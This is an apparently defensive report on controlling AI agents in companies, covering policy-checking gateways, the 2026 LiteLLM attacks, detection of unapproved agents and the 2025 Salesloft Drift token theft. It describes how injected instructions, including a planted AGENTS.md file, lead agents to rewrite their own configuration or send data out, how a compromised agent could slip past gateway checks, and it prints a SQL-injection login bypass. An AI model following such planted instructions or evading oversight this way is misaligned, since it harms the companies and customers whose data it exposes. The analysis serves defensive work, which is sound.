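A system could also weigh probabilities instead of treating every possible influence as certain. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) assigns probabilities to basic facts about an agent's actions, then uses Datalog rules to calculate the probability of other facts that follow from them, such as whether a piece of data is sensitive. This could let more legitimate work through, but the company would have to decide how likely a leak must be before the system refuses a call.

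### Someone has to write the rules

PCAS enforces the rules a company has written, which may differ from the ones it meant to write. For example, the first version of the PCAS paper included a rule that refused any flight cancellation if the customer gave "accidental booking" as the reason. According to the later version, the airline's policy allows such cancellations within 24 hours of booking. Under the original rule, PCAS would always have refused them.

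The later rules have gaps too. In the airline tests, the agent needs the customer's confirmation before changing a reservation, but a "yes" anywhere earlier in the conversation counts, even if it concerned a different reservation. The written policies also allow only one tool call at a time, but no Datalog rule encodes this limit. Agents made several calls at once in about 34 percent of airline turns that used tools, with or without PCAS.

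Palumbo and colleagues wrote their rules with help from Claude Code and then reviewed them by hand. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, by Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, automates more of the work by turning policy documents into code that checks each tool call before it runs. Someone still has to verify the result, but this is easier with formal rules than with a prompt, because a company can run the rules against old cases and see exactly which calls they would have blocked.

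Some policies also require judgement. In another example from Palumbo and colleagues, an assistant may tell a manager when an employee is free but may not reveal a medical appointment. The rule uses a language model to check whether the reply gives away why the employee is busy. If the model fails to detect a cleverly worded hint, PCAS will let the reply through, so the guarantee depends on the model's answer being correct.

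For the AgentDojo test, Costa and colleagues labeled a field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. That was reasonable for testing the mechanism, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Treating everything an outsider can edit as untrusted would be safer, but it would also mean refusing more legitimate calls.

### What a gateway can't see

PCAS and FIDES both rely on the agent's conversation, but a gateway in front of the tools receives only part of it. If the agent used a built-in tool to read order A-2210 from a spreadsheet on the laptop, the gateway would have no record of that read and therefore no basis for refusing the email.

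Searching the email for text from earlier results would catch a direct copy but miss a paraphrase, a translation or a customer's address written backwards. A language model can produce any of these if it follows an injected instruction to do so.

The gateway could treat every earlier result in the same conversation as having influenced the email, as the session limit in Liu's test does. It would then have to identify which calls belong to the same conversation. Since the July revision removed MCP's session identifiers, the gateway has to rely on the user's token, which may cover several conversations, or on a trace identifier that the agent supplies. If it merges two conversations, it blocks harmless emails. If a compromised agent starts a new trace after opening A-2210, the gateway won't connect that order to the email.

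A checkpoint that receives the whole conversation, either in the agent's own software or through Anthropic's inference hooks, can do better. But it still cannot determine which parts of the conversation the model used. Costa and colleagues mention a method that identifies the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. With that method, the agent could draft the $84 confirmation without order A-2210 in its context, and the reader check would let the email through.

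## LiteLLM in 2026: attacks on the gateway itself

A gateway that receives whole conversations is an attractive target, especially if it also holds the keys that agents could otherwise use to bypass it. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) calls LiteLLM the most popular open-source gateway for language models. LiteLLM twice released versions containing malware in 2026. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) also listed two LiteLLM flaws as exploited.

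### One program with all the keys

Companies run LiteLLM on their own servers to reach models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others through one interface. It can also act as a gateway for MCP tools. LiteLLM gives each team or agent a separate key. It checks the key on each request, attaches the provider's key and forwards the request, so the agent never handles the provider's key. Administrators use a master key to create the other keys and change settings.

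Without a gateway, each agent would store the provider's key. In a company with two hundred agents, a thief could steal the key from any of them, and the company would have to update them all to replace it. A gateway lets the company replace the key in one place and cut off one agent without affecting the others. But anyone who breaks into the gateway can get the keys for every provider and tool, along with the prompts that pass through it and any logs it stores.

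Suppose the gateway in the refund example holds the key for the order server. A thief could copy that key and read orders from another computer, and the gateway would log nothing.

In March 2026, LiteLLM reported that its logging of guardrail results could leak keys too. Guardrails are checks that customers can add to requests. If a custom guardrail returned the whole request, the log could include its authorization header with a working key in plain text. The header could also end up in OpenTelemetry traces, where anyone with access to the tracing system could read it.

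### March: two poisoned releases

On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages. They needed only the right to publish, not access to any customer's gateway.

The attackers stole LiteLLM's publishing credentials through Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner. The automated pipeline that tests and publishes LiteLLM's releases installed the newest version of Trivy without checking a version number or hash. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, a malicious Trivy release therefore ran inside the pipeline and stole the credentials that the attackers used to publish on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) is more cautious about the cause but also traces the attack to Trivy. It finds that the attackers bypassed the pipeline and uploaded the packages directly.

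The malware collected cloud credentials, SSH keys, database passwords and environment variables, where many programs keep their keys. It sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026) also lists command histories and cryptocurrency wallets among the data collected. Version 1.82.8 installed a file that Python processes each time it starts, so the malware ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM. Some people had LiteLLM installed only because an agent framework or MCP server they used depended on it.

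Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* gives at least two hours, and Integrity360, another security company, puts PyPI's quarantine at 13:38, about three hours after publication. The longer figures fit the other events better. By Integrity360's timeline, researchers discovered the malware at 11:48, after LiteLLM's 40 minutes had passed. They found it because a bug in it had crashed one of their machines. LiteLLM warns anyone who installed or upgraded the package from PyPI between 10:39 and 16:00, which is the safest window for a company checking its records.

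LiteLLM's notice doesn't give the number of stolen credentials. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports more than 2,500 affected organisations and 434,000 affected software pipelines, but it is an AI-generated summary, and an affected pipeline isn't the same as a stolen key. Sonatype's average of three million downloads a day implies about 250,000 in two hours. That estimate includes downloads of older versions and, as with postmark-mcp, is a poor guide to the number of victims.

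The evidence that attackers used what they stole is better. *AI Autopsy* (Williams, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz saw them testing stolen secrets in as little as 24 hours, with activity in Amazon's cloud and on GitHub. Investigators later linked the campaign to a hacking group called TeamPCP. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police have charged two men they allege are members.

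### April: an injection through the login check

The April flaw, CVE-2026-42208, was in the code that checks callers' keys. OSV's *GHSA-r75f-5x8p-qvmc* (2026) explains that LiteLLM mixed the key supplied by the caller into a database query. In simplified form, such a query looks like this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM keys WHERE token = 'sk-4817'
```

If a caller sends `' OR 'a' = 'a` instead of a key, the query becomes:

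```sql
SELECT * FROM keys WHERE token = '' OR 'a' = 'a'
```

Since "a" always equals "a", this matches every key in the table. More elaborate inputs can read or change other tables. This attack is called SQL injection. It resembles prompt injection, except that databases have a reliable way to keep data and instructions apart. The program sends the query and the caller's value separately, and the database never treats the value as part of the query.

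The attacker needed only a network connection to the gateway, because the flaw was in the login check itself. OSV's record lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10, with a high impact on the secrecy and integrity of data. The database can contain keys for model providers as well as LiteLLM's own, so a successful attack could expose both.

Attacks began about 36 hours after the advisory spread. GitHub's advisory database had published it on 24 April. According to NVD, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 8 May and set a deadline of 11 May for fixing it. The listing confirms that attackers exploited the flaw, but not whose data they took.

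Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* lists versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 as affected. That range includes 1.82.6, which LiteLLM had recommended in March as a safe version to stay on. It was free of the malware, but a company that stayed on it was exposed a month later.

LiteLLM now plans to release fixes for its most severe flaws through a private registry before publishing them, because attackers with AI agents can quickly work out an attack from a public patch. Customers with access to the registry get more time to update, but everyone else stays vulnerable for longer. An attacker who gets into the registry would also see the fixes as early as those customers do.

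### June: a test that ran commands

In June, CISA listed another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, as exploited. It was in the endpoints that let users test an MCP server before adding it. The gateway would run any command included in a request to test a local server. OX Security had criticised the same behaviour in MCP's developer kits.

LiteLLM describes the same endpoints in a notice about a related identifier, CVE-2026-30623. Before the fix, an attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key, but it didn't have to be an administrator's, so any employee's or agent's key could be enough. The attacker's command ran inside the gateway and might have been able to read its keys or change its settings. The first stable version with LiteLLM's fix was 1.83.7, which also fixed the injection flaw. A company that had updated in April was therefore probably safe before the June listing.

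CISA's listing again confirms exploitation but does not show what the attackers obtained. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that attackers searched LiteLLM's running process for the master key and checked which models the gateway could reach.

The need for a valid key did not protect every gateway. In September, Shriki reported that 9.6 percent of roughly 3,000 gateways scanned on the public internet accepted a default master key or required no authentication. Another flaw let a caller open an MCP session with an invented token, and Wiz confirmed that it worked on hundreds of gateways. Someone with a key could also run commands with full control of the machine through LiteLLM's custom guardrails, which enforce policy with code that the gateway executes.

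### October: a malicious release with a valid signature

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its pipeline with isolated build steps and began signing its Docker images, the ready-to-run packages that many customers install. On 21 October, the new pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a tool in which AI agents proposed changes to code on GitHub:

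1. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM committed a file containing the tool's master key to a public repository. LiteLLM removed the file and noted that it had to revoke the key, but never did.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the tool and copied a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave full access to every repository, far more than an agent needs to propose a change.
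3. With this access, the attacker ran jobs that copied secrets from LiteLLM's build systems, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker used the owner's token to turn off protections on the release system and point it to a malicious repository.
5. One stolen token started the release, and another approved it.

Approval normally required a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule the same week to publish releases faster. The attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token, but Jensen and Wang believe the attacker used separate identities to avoid conspicuous entries in the audit log. A reviewer would have seen one engineer start a release and another approve it.

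The release appeared at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00. The package was gone from PyPI by 13:23, and the Docker images were gone by 14:20. In March, the official Docker image had been safe because it used fixed versions of its components. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this time the general tags `latest` and `main-stable` pointed to infected images. The malware also took the model providers' keys from the gateway's database.

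Martin cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could access. Criminals do this to run models at the victim's expense. As of 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

### What would have helped

| Measure | March and October malware | April injection | June test endpoints |
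|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | Some stolen keys would have expired before use | Same, for any keys in the database | A key leaked long before would no longer have worked |
| Provider keys held outside the gateway | Little help if the malware could request them as the gateway does | Yes, the database would not have contained them | Little help, for the same reason |
| Logs in separate storage | Would have preserved evidence | Would have preserved evidence | Would have preserved evidence |
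| No public exposure | No | Yes, against outsiders | Yes, against outsiders |
| Pinned releases | Yes, if pinned to an earlier version | No, and pinning could delay the fix | No, and pinning could delay the fix |

Short-lived credentials would have stopped the October attack at its start. The attacker used the exposed master key 136 days after LiteLLM published it. With a 90-day limit, the key would have expired in August. After March, LiteLLM switched to short-lived credentials for its releases. These limit what a thief can do with a copied publishing token, but the October attacker could run the pipeline, which could obtain a new credential itself.

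Attackers took about 24 hours to test customers' stolen keys in March and four and a half in October, so keys that expired after an hour would often have been useless to them. Short expiry times are less reliable when malware stays on the machine, as the October version's backdoor allowed, because it can steal each new key. Spending limits set with the model provider also help, since a budget in the gateway doesn't apply to a thief who uses the provider's key elsewhere.

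Many companies keep keys in a vault, a separate service that releases them to approved programs. This protects the keys from someone who can read only the gateway's database. But the gateway has to fetch a key to use it, so malware inside the gateway can usually fetch it too. A stronger design has a separate program attach the key after the request leaves the gateway. An intruder could then misuse the key while inside the gateway but couldn't copy it. The separate program would hold every key, but it does much less than LiteLLM, so it is easier to secure.

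Logs sent to another system are useful only if the gateway can add entries but not delete them. An attacker who could write to LiteLLM's database in April could have altered any logs stored there, but a remote copy would have survived. The gateway should remove authorization headers from log entries before sending them, or an attacker could steal keys from the copy as well. An intruder who controls the gateway can still stop sending entries or send false ones, so the company should also compare the log with the model provider's usage records.

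Keeping a gateway off the public internet would have stopped outsiders from exploiting the April and June flaws directly. Employees and compromised agents on the company network could still reach it. Restricting outgoing traffic also helps against the malware, because a gateway needs to contact only a short list of model providers and tools, which wouldn't have included the lookalike domains. Restrictions on the gateway wouldn't protect a developer who installed the package on a laptop with unrestricted internet access.

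As with the MCP Inspector, pinning also delays fixes. A company could wait three days before installing ordinary releases. This would have avoided the malware in both March and October, since each malicious release was removed within hours. Three days would have been too long for the April fix, so security updates need a faster route, with someone checking that the advisory is real. A valid signature isn't enough for this check, because the malicious version 1.107.0 did come from LiteLLM's pipeline.

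### When the gateway is down

If every agent depends on one gateway, a gateway failure can stop them all at once. In April 2026, a fault in LiteLLM turned brief database problems into full outages. When the database stopped responding, the gateway typically froze for 30 to 120 seconds, and Kubernetes, which many customers use to run it, treated it as failed and restarted it. In September, a bug in how LiteLLM recorded failed requests used up the memory on one customer's servers. A single process reached 61 gigabytes, and the customer's users received thousands of errors.

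The company has to decide in advance whether agents should stop in such cases or continue without the gateway. Because the gateway holds the keys, agents that continue would need another route with keys of their own. A compromised agent could use that route at any time, and anyone able to crash the gateway could cause agents to run without its checks.

Blocking everything avoids this, but then every gateway fault interrupts the business, and attackers have an easy way to cause an interruption. In a long outage, staff may find their own ways to connect agents, which the company might not discover until later.

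For most companies, the best default is to block calls that send data out or change something, and to allow a few harmless ones through a restricted backup. The refund agent could still use the public help pages to answer questions, with a separate key that has a low spending limit and no access to customer data. It couldn't open orders, send emails or call `process_refund`. An employee could handle urgent refunds directly in the company's systems, where the usual permissions and logs still apply.

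If only the policy decision point is down, the gateway can apply its last copy of the rules for a few minutes. It would still refuse an $840 refund, but it might miss that an employee had just lost access. If only the log storage is down, the gateway can save records on its own disk and send them later. The space for these records needs a fixed limit, and the gateway should refuse consequential calls once that limit is reached. Otherwise, a logging failure could bring down the gateway, as it did in September.

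Running a second copy of the gateway helps when one machine fails, but not when both copies have the same bug or malicious release. After the October attack, a company that had installed version 1.107.0 needed to take its gateway offline and replace every key the gateway could reach. A company that has never worked without its gateway may hesitate to take it offline, so it should practise by switching the gateway off for an hour at a quiet time.

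## Unapproved agents on staff computers: a 2026 detection study

A gateway controls only the agents that connect through it. Its rules, logs and spending limits don't cover an employee who installs a different agent or uses the approved one with a personal account. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) presents a program that searches Windows computers for such agents. The program found all 12 test agents in most runs and raised no false alarms. However, the test conditions were favourable, and in daily use it could easily miss an agent that an employee wrote at home.

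Unapproved use of AI seems to be common, although the best figures are rough. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, in which 44 percent of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. Those uses include pasting text into a chatbot. They also cite Snyk, which sells security software for developers. Snyk examined nearly 10,000 developer environments in 2026 and found that 50.8 percent of developers had at least one MCP server installed, though this counts approved servers too.

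### What the gateway never receives

Suppose a support employee finds the company's refund agent too slow and installs another one on their laptop, with a local MCP server for the customer database. The agent and the server exchange messages within the laptop, so the gateway never receives them. The server signs in to the database with the employee's login.

The employee asks the agent for a summary of the week's refunds, and the agent opens fifty orders. The gateway's limit of ten lookups a minute doesn't apply, and the gateway logs nothing. The database records fifty reads by an employee who was allowed to make them. On the network, the company sees an encrypted connection from a staff laptop to a service the company pays for, and blocking that connection would lock out the employee as well as the agent.

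The agent's connection to its model is easier to notice, but network equipment can't identify which program opened it, so an unapproved script looks the same as an approved application that uses the same provider. Traffic from a laptop at home may not pass through that equipment, and an agent that runs its model on the laptop makes no outside connection to a model.

### What agents leave behind on a computer

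Canale and Soulis therefore look for evidence on the computer itself. They distinguish six layers of it: the software's identity (such as its file name and signature), running processes, network connections, installation records, configuration, and the history of past use that Windows and the agents keep. Their nine classes of agents and related software differ in where the main evidence lies:

| Class | Example | Main evidence |
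|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code | Identity, processes, network, configuration, history |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop with Cowork | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
| AI code editors | Cursor | Identity, network, installation, configuration, history |
| Agents inside ordinary code editors | GitHub Copilot | Network, installation, configuration |
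| Programs that run models locally | Ollama | All six layers |
| AI browsers and browser extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A short Python script | Processes, network |
| Supporting software | MCP servers | Processes, configuration |

Home-made agents are the hardest to find because Windows identifies only Python, the program that runs the script, so an inventory of installed software misses them. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security product, can now discover running agents, but it also works from a list of known products.

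Even when an agent isn't running, its configuration files show which tools it could reach. Cursor, for example, lists its MCP servers in `~/.cursor/mcp.json`, and Codex lists them in `~/.codex/config.toml`. Many agents also read a file inside the project folder. The tested version of the detector didn't check those files, so it would miss a server an employee declared there.

A company might instead look for behaviour typical of agents, such as keeping a connection open to an outside service while running commands, but ordinary developer tools do this too. Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if they behave identically and differ only in identity, for instance because one contacts a language model and the other a package registry. A detector that relies only on behaviour must flag both twins or neither.

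The study's program, Agent Detector, uses both behaviour and identity to detect agents. Every hour it reads the computer's processes, network connections and DNS cache, a temporary record of recently contacted names and their addresses. It compares these with a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for AI services. It reports a probable agent if a program is connected to a known model service and has started a shell, a program that runs commands. It also checks installation records and configuration, but it doesn't read prompts or conversations, and it notes that an access key exists without recording the key.

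### Twelve agents and nine harmless programs

The 12 test agents were simulations. Most connected to a real model provider with an invalid key and ran a harmless command every five seconds. The nine harmless programs included three that behaved like agents and five developer tasks, such as installing a package. Each test lasted about half a minute and included three scans. Canale and Soulis ran the whole set on one laptop, five times with an ordinary user's rights and five times as an administrator. They compared their program with three simpler methods.

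| Method | Agents found in most runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| Script interpreter with a connection and a shell | 9 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Any program with a connection and a shell | 10 of 12 | 4 of 9 |
| Agent Detector, ordinary user | 12 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| Agent Detector, administrator | 11 of 12 | 0 of 9 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and the installation of an ordinary package, which supports the argument for checking identity. The results are weaker evidence of Agent Detector's accuracy. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of harmless programs would still have about a 7.5 percent chance of clearing all nine (0.75^9 ≈ 0.075). With an ordinary user's rights, Agent Detector also found two of the 12 agents in only three of the five runs.

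Canale and Soulis had also corrected the detector after seeing earlier results on the same tests. One version flagged a harmless script that had inherited a setting for an AI service, and the next missed the agents whose providers use shared content-delivery networks, whose servers carry traffic for many unrelated websites. They acknowledge that the tests that exposed these faults can show that the corrections work, but not how well the detector would do on new cases.

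### Which agents it missed

Agent Detector missed three more agents in every run. One reached its model through a relay, a server that passes requests on under a different name. The relay's address was in the agent's code but not in the catalogue. Another ran for five seconds and finished before the scan. The third ran inside WSL 2, a Linux virtual machine in Windows, where the detector can't detect processes or connections.

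The detector can also miss an agent that it is able to recognise, depending on when it scans. When Canale and Soulis scanned an intermittently active agent at 40 random moments, they found it 15 times. If hourly scans were independent, an agent that worked like this for eight hours would have about a 98 percent chance of being detected at least once. An agent used for only ten minutes would have about a 6 percent chance, because it would probably not be running when a scan took place.

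A long-lived connection can also hide an agent. If the provider uses a shared content-delivery network, Agent Detector can recognise the connection only while the provider's name is still in the DNS cache. In tests with four such providers, it couldn't identify any of the connections after 295 seconds, although all were still open. Anthropic publishes a fixed range of addresses for its service, so connections to it remain recognisable.

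These limits matter less for packaged products, whose installation records and configuration files remain between uses. An hourly scan can give a company a useful inventory of known agents if someone keeps the catalogue current, but it is unreliable for detecting scripts. Sysmon, a Microsoft tool that records new processes and connections as they occur, could help detect short-lived agents. Canale and Soulis recommend this kind of continuous monitoring but didn't test it.

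An agent can also leave behind scripts and MCP servers that nobody approved, and some of those scripts may themselves call a model and create more. Canale and Soulis describe the growth with this equation:

```
X(next month) = (1 − δ + σφ) · X(this month) + ρA
```

In the model, X is the number of unapproved items, and a share δ of them disappears each month. The A employees with unapproved agents each add ρ items a month. A share φ of the items can also create new items on their own, at a rate of σ each per month. The total grows exponentially if σφ is larger than δ. For example, if σφ is 0.10 and 5 percent of the items disappear each month, the total grows without limit. If 15 percent disappear and each of these employees adds half an item a month, it levels off at ten items per employee. Nobody has measured σ, so the model can't be used to tell whether a real company faces unlimited growth.

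### Settings that staff can't override

When Agent Detector finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice with a link to the company's AI policy, and records that the employee clicked to accept it. It doesn't block the agent. Canale and Soulis argue that blocking agents too early drives staff to personal devices, which the company can't monitor. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The record doesn't prove that anyone read the notice, because any program running under the employee's account, including the agent, could write the same entry.

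A company can place stricter limits on an agent it has approved. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes a policy file for Claude Code that an administrator installs in a system folder. Its values override the employee's settings and any project's settings. The policy can, for example, prevent Claude Code from reading certain files or require staff to sign in to the company's organisation instead of a personal one. OpenAI's Codex has a comparable file, according to PromptArmor, a company that offers to design such policies.

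Someone with administrator rights on the laptop can edit the policy file, although the company's device management software can restore it on a schedule. The policy applies only to Claude Code, so a developer can avoid it by using another program, and it doesn't cover Cowork sessions in the cloud. If a company delivers policies by two methods, Claude Code by default applies most settings only from the higher-priority one and shows no warning about the other. An administrator should therefore check on an actual laptop which policy is in force.

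### Lists of permitted servers

By default, anyone using Claude Code can connect it to any MCP server. Administrators can install a file that limits users to a fixed set of servers. If the company's gateway is the only server in the file, employees can't add a local server for the customer database. But the file doesn't cover the connectors that Claude's desktop app supplies to its own sessions. Those connectors have separate controls.

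Administrators can also let employees choose servers from an approved list. They have to lock the list, or employees can add to it in their own settings. They should identify each server by its web address or exact launch command. A rule that permits a server called "github" offers no protection, because employees choose the names.

Even an exact command match doesn't guarantee that the same code will run. Claude Code ignores environment variables when it compares commands, and some variables change what a program loads at startup. If the command names a package without a version, it may also fetch a newer release, which is how a backdoor like the one in postmark-mcp could get in. An agent allowed to run commands may not need an MCP server, because it can write a script that contacts the database directly.

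### Closing the direct route to the model

Companies can also stop giving model providers' keys to staff. With Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway*, which a company runs itself, developers sign in with their work accounts and the gateway adds the provider's key to their requests, much as LiteLLM does.

This doesn't stop employees from buying their own keys. Anthropic says its gateway can't force traffic to go through it, and suggests blocking connections to `api.anthropic.com` from everywhere except the gateway. The block also breaks a safety check that Claude Code makes before it fetches a web page, so Anthropic tells administrators to turn that check off. Other providers need their own blocks, and the list can get long. Canale and Soulis's catalogue includes 25 entries for services that resell many models through one address, and 7 for known relays. Blocking connections also doesn't stop models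 that run on the laptop itself.

A company can control keys for its data more easily than keys for models, because employees can't buy the data keys elsewhere. If the customer database accepts automated access only with credentials held by the tool gateway, an unapproved agent has to use the employee's ordinary login, perhaps by operating a web browser. The agent can then open the same orders as the employee, but the database can still limit how many records one person may view or export.

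### Personal accounts and devices

Requiring a company login stops staff from using personal accounts in Claude Code on a managed laptop, but they can still use them in other agents or on a chatbot's website. Agent Detector wouldn't catch the website use, because it is designed to ignore browser connections, which the company's web filter is meant to handle.

On a computer that an employee owns, the company has no policy file, no scan and usually no network block, so it must rely mainly on controls in the services that hold the data. It can set many of these services to refuse sign-ins from devices it doesn't manage, though an employee could still photograph a screen or email a file home. When one SaaS service has been given access to another, the connection doesn't involve a staff computer, so none of these device controls affects it.

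### A planted file that changes an agent's settings

An approved agent can also escape control if someone changes its configuration. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported an attack on a customer's computer through a file called `AGENTS.md`. Coding agents look for this file in the folder where they start and treat its contents as instructions. The customer's copy was in the Downloads folder, and nobody knew how it got there. It led the agent to try to install a known malicious package, which Forever Security blocked.

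A website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and in this attack the file contained instructions for the agent to rewrite its own configuration. This might let an attacker add an MCP server or redirect the agent's traffic away from the company's gateway. Forever Security reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that Forever Security sells monitoring for agents, so its report is also advertising.

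Forever Security says OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because agents are supposed to follow these files. That seems too generous to the vendors, since an agent could ask for approval before it changes its own settings or follows instructions from a downloaded file. Meanwhile, companies can tell staff to start agents only in project folders. A fixed server list also helps, because Claude Code then wouldn't load a server that the planted file added to the employee's own settings.

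Attackers have also targeted configuration with malicious files. Google Cloud describes one in a fake coding challenge that could cause a developer's editor to download and run code. Security scanners failed to detect the file for several days, and Google linked it to a known attacker.

A company should therefore monitor agents' configuration as well as their actions. It can store a hash of each configuration file and send an alert to its SIEM when the file changes, as with a pinned tool definition. Employees change many settings for good reasons, so alerts should focus on new MCP servers, changed model addresses and looser permissions. The company can also watch the gateway's log for missing traffic. If Claude Code is active on an employee's laptop but its requests have stopped reaching the gateway, someone should check where they are going.

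## Salesloft Drift in 2025: stolen access to SaaS data

Drift is an AI chat product that companies put on their websites to answer visitors' questions. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, where they kept sales and support records. In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift to copy data from those customers' Salesforce accounts. The attackers didn't need to break into any customer's laptop, agent or gateway.

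Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) refers to "a small number of customers". Both can be true because Google counted possible victims and 700 companies are a small share of Salesforce's customers.

### An OAuth grant, step by step

Suppose the company in the refund example adds Drift to its website and connects it to the customer database, so that the chatbot can tell visitors about their orders. The connection works like this:

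1. An administrator clicks "Connect" in Drift. Drift sends the administrator's browser to the database's login page with a list of scopes, which are the permissions Drift wants, such as reading orders.
2. The administrator signs in and consents to the scopes. Drift never receives the password.
3. The database sends the browser back to Drift with a one-time code. Drift's server exchanges the code for an access token and a refresh token.
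4. Drift attaches the access token to every request, and the database returns only data that the scopes cover. The access token typically expires within hours.
5. Drift then uses the refresh token to get a new access token without anybody signing in. Depending on the service, this can continue until someone revokes the grant.

Drift has to store the tokens because it works when the administrator isn't there. Agarwal, writing for the security company Averlon, describes the same arrangement for apps that connect to Google. A typical token works for anyone who has a copy. Bradbury, Okta's security chief, told CyberScoop that current mechanisms don't require tying tokens to anything that would prevent their reuse.

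Changing the administrator's password may not help either. Wes (2026), in *The account stealing your data may not be human*, warns that the app's access grant can stay active after a company resets the password and second login factor.

Drift's requests go straight from its servers to the database, so they bypass the company's gateway. A thief who copies the token sends requests from another computer, and these bypass the gateway too. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that customers had extended their trust to Salesloft's cloud, though most of them probably saw Drift as just another approved Salesforce app. Of the four places where the company could monitor the refund, only the database's log would record these requests.

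### From Salesloft's code to its customers' records

Salesloft, the sales software company that owned Drift, hired the incident response firm Mandiant to investigate. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for Drift customers' connections.

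According to SpecterOps, the attackers moved from GitHub to Amazon using deployment secrets that Salesloft kept in GitHub. In its closing summary, Mandiant reports that the attackers copied code and secrets stored in environment variables, which fits this explanation. Mandiant doesn't explain there how they first got into GitHub. CyberScoop had listed that in September among the details Salesloft was withholding.

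The attackers used the tokens to access Salesforce from 8 to 18 August. Google's report, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), describes how the attackers counted each customer's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported large amounts of data. Afterwards, they searched the data for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Support cases are a good place to look for these credentials because customers paste them in when asking for help.

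### Five days in Cloudflare's account

Cloudflare (2025), a network and security company that used Drift on its website, published a timeline of what the attackers did in its Salesforce account. All times are in UTC.

| Time | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| 12 August, 22:14 | Logged in with the stolen credential and listed the types of record |
| 13 August, 19:33 | Looked up the structure of support cases and ran a broad query on them |
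| 14 August, 00:17 to 11:09 | Counted accounts, contacts and users; checked how many requests Salesforce would allow |
| 16 August, 19:28 | Counted the support cases |
| 17 August, 11:11:56 | Started a bulk export of the cases from a new address |
| 17 August, 11:15:18 | Finished the export |
| 17 August, 11:15:42 | Deleted the export job |

The export took 3 minutes and 22 seconds and included the text of support cases but not attachments. When Cloudflare searched the same data, it found 104 of its own access tokens. It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity involving them.

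Deleting the job removed the main evidence of the export. Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from what it calls residual logs, and its timeline includes logins, source addresses, requests and the full text of many queries. Larsen and colleagues also report that the attackers deleted jobs but didn't affect the logs. Presumably the stolen account could delete its own jobs but had no control over Salesforce's records of them.

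Google told affected companies to review Salesforce Event Monitoring logs for the account Drift used, login activity from the Drift app, and `UniqueQuery` events, which contain the queries that ran. It also told them to ask Salesforce support for the attackers' exact queries, so a company's own copy of the logs may not be enough.

The logs were good evidence, but Cloudflare didn't detect the attack from them in time. It learned of the attack from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, six days after the export and eleven days after the first login.

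### How the companies cut off access

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, so the stolen tokens no longer worked there. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store. The attackers had finished their attack on Cloudflare three days earlier.

Salesloft also asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, so customers who reconnected promptly gave new tokens to a product that investigators had not yet cleared. Neither Salesloft nor Google reports that attackers stole any of the new tokens, and Salesforce disabled Drift's connection on 28 August. But a supplier should find out how attackers got the old tokens before it asks customers for new ones.

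Salesloft initially said customers who hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August, Google reported that attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection. Elastic investigated without having been notified and found that Drift Email had exposed one employee's inbox. Some of the messages contained credentials that might still have worked.

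Other connections used API keys instead of OAuth. Salesloft handled the OAuth connections centrally, but customers had to revoke API keys themselves in each connected service. A company that relied on Salesloft to cut off all access could have left some of these keys active.

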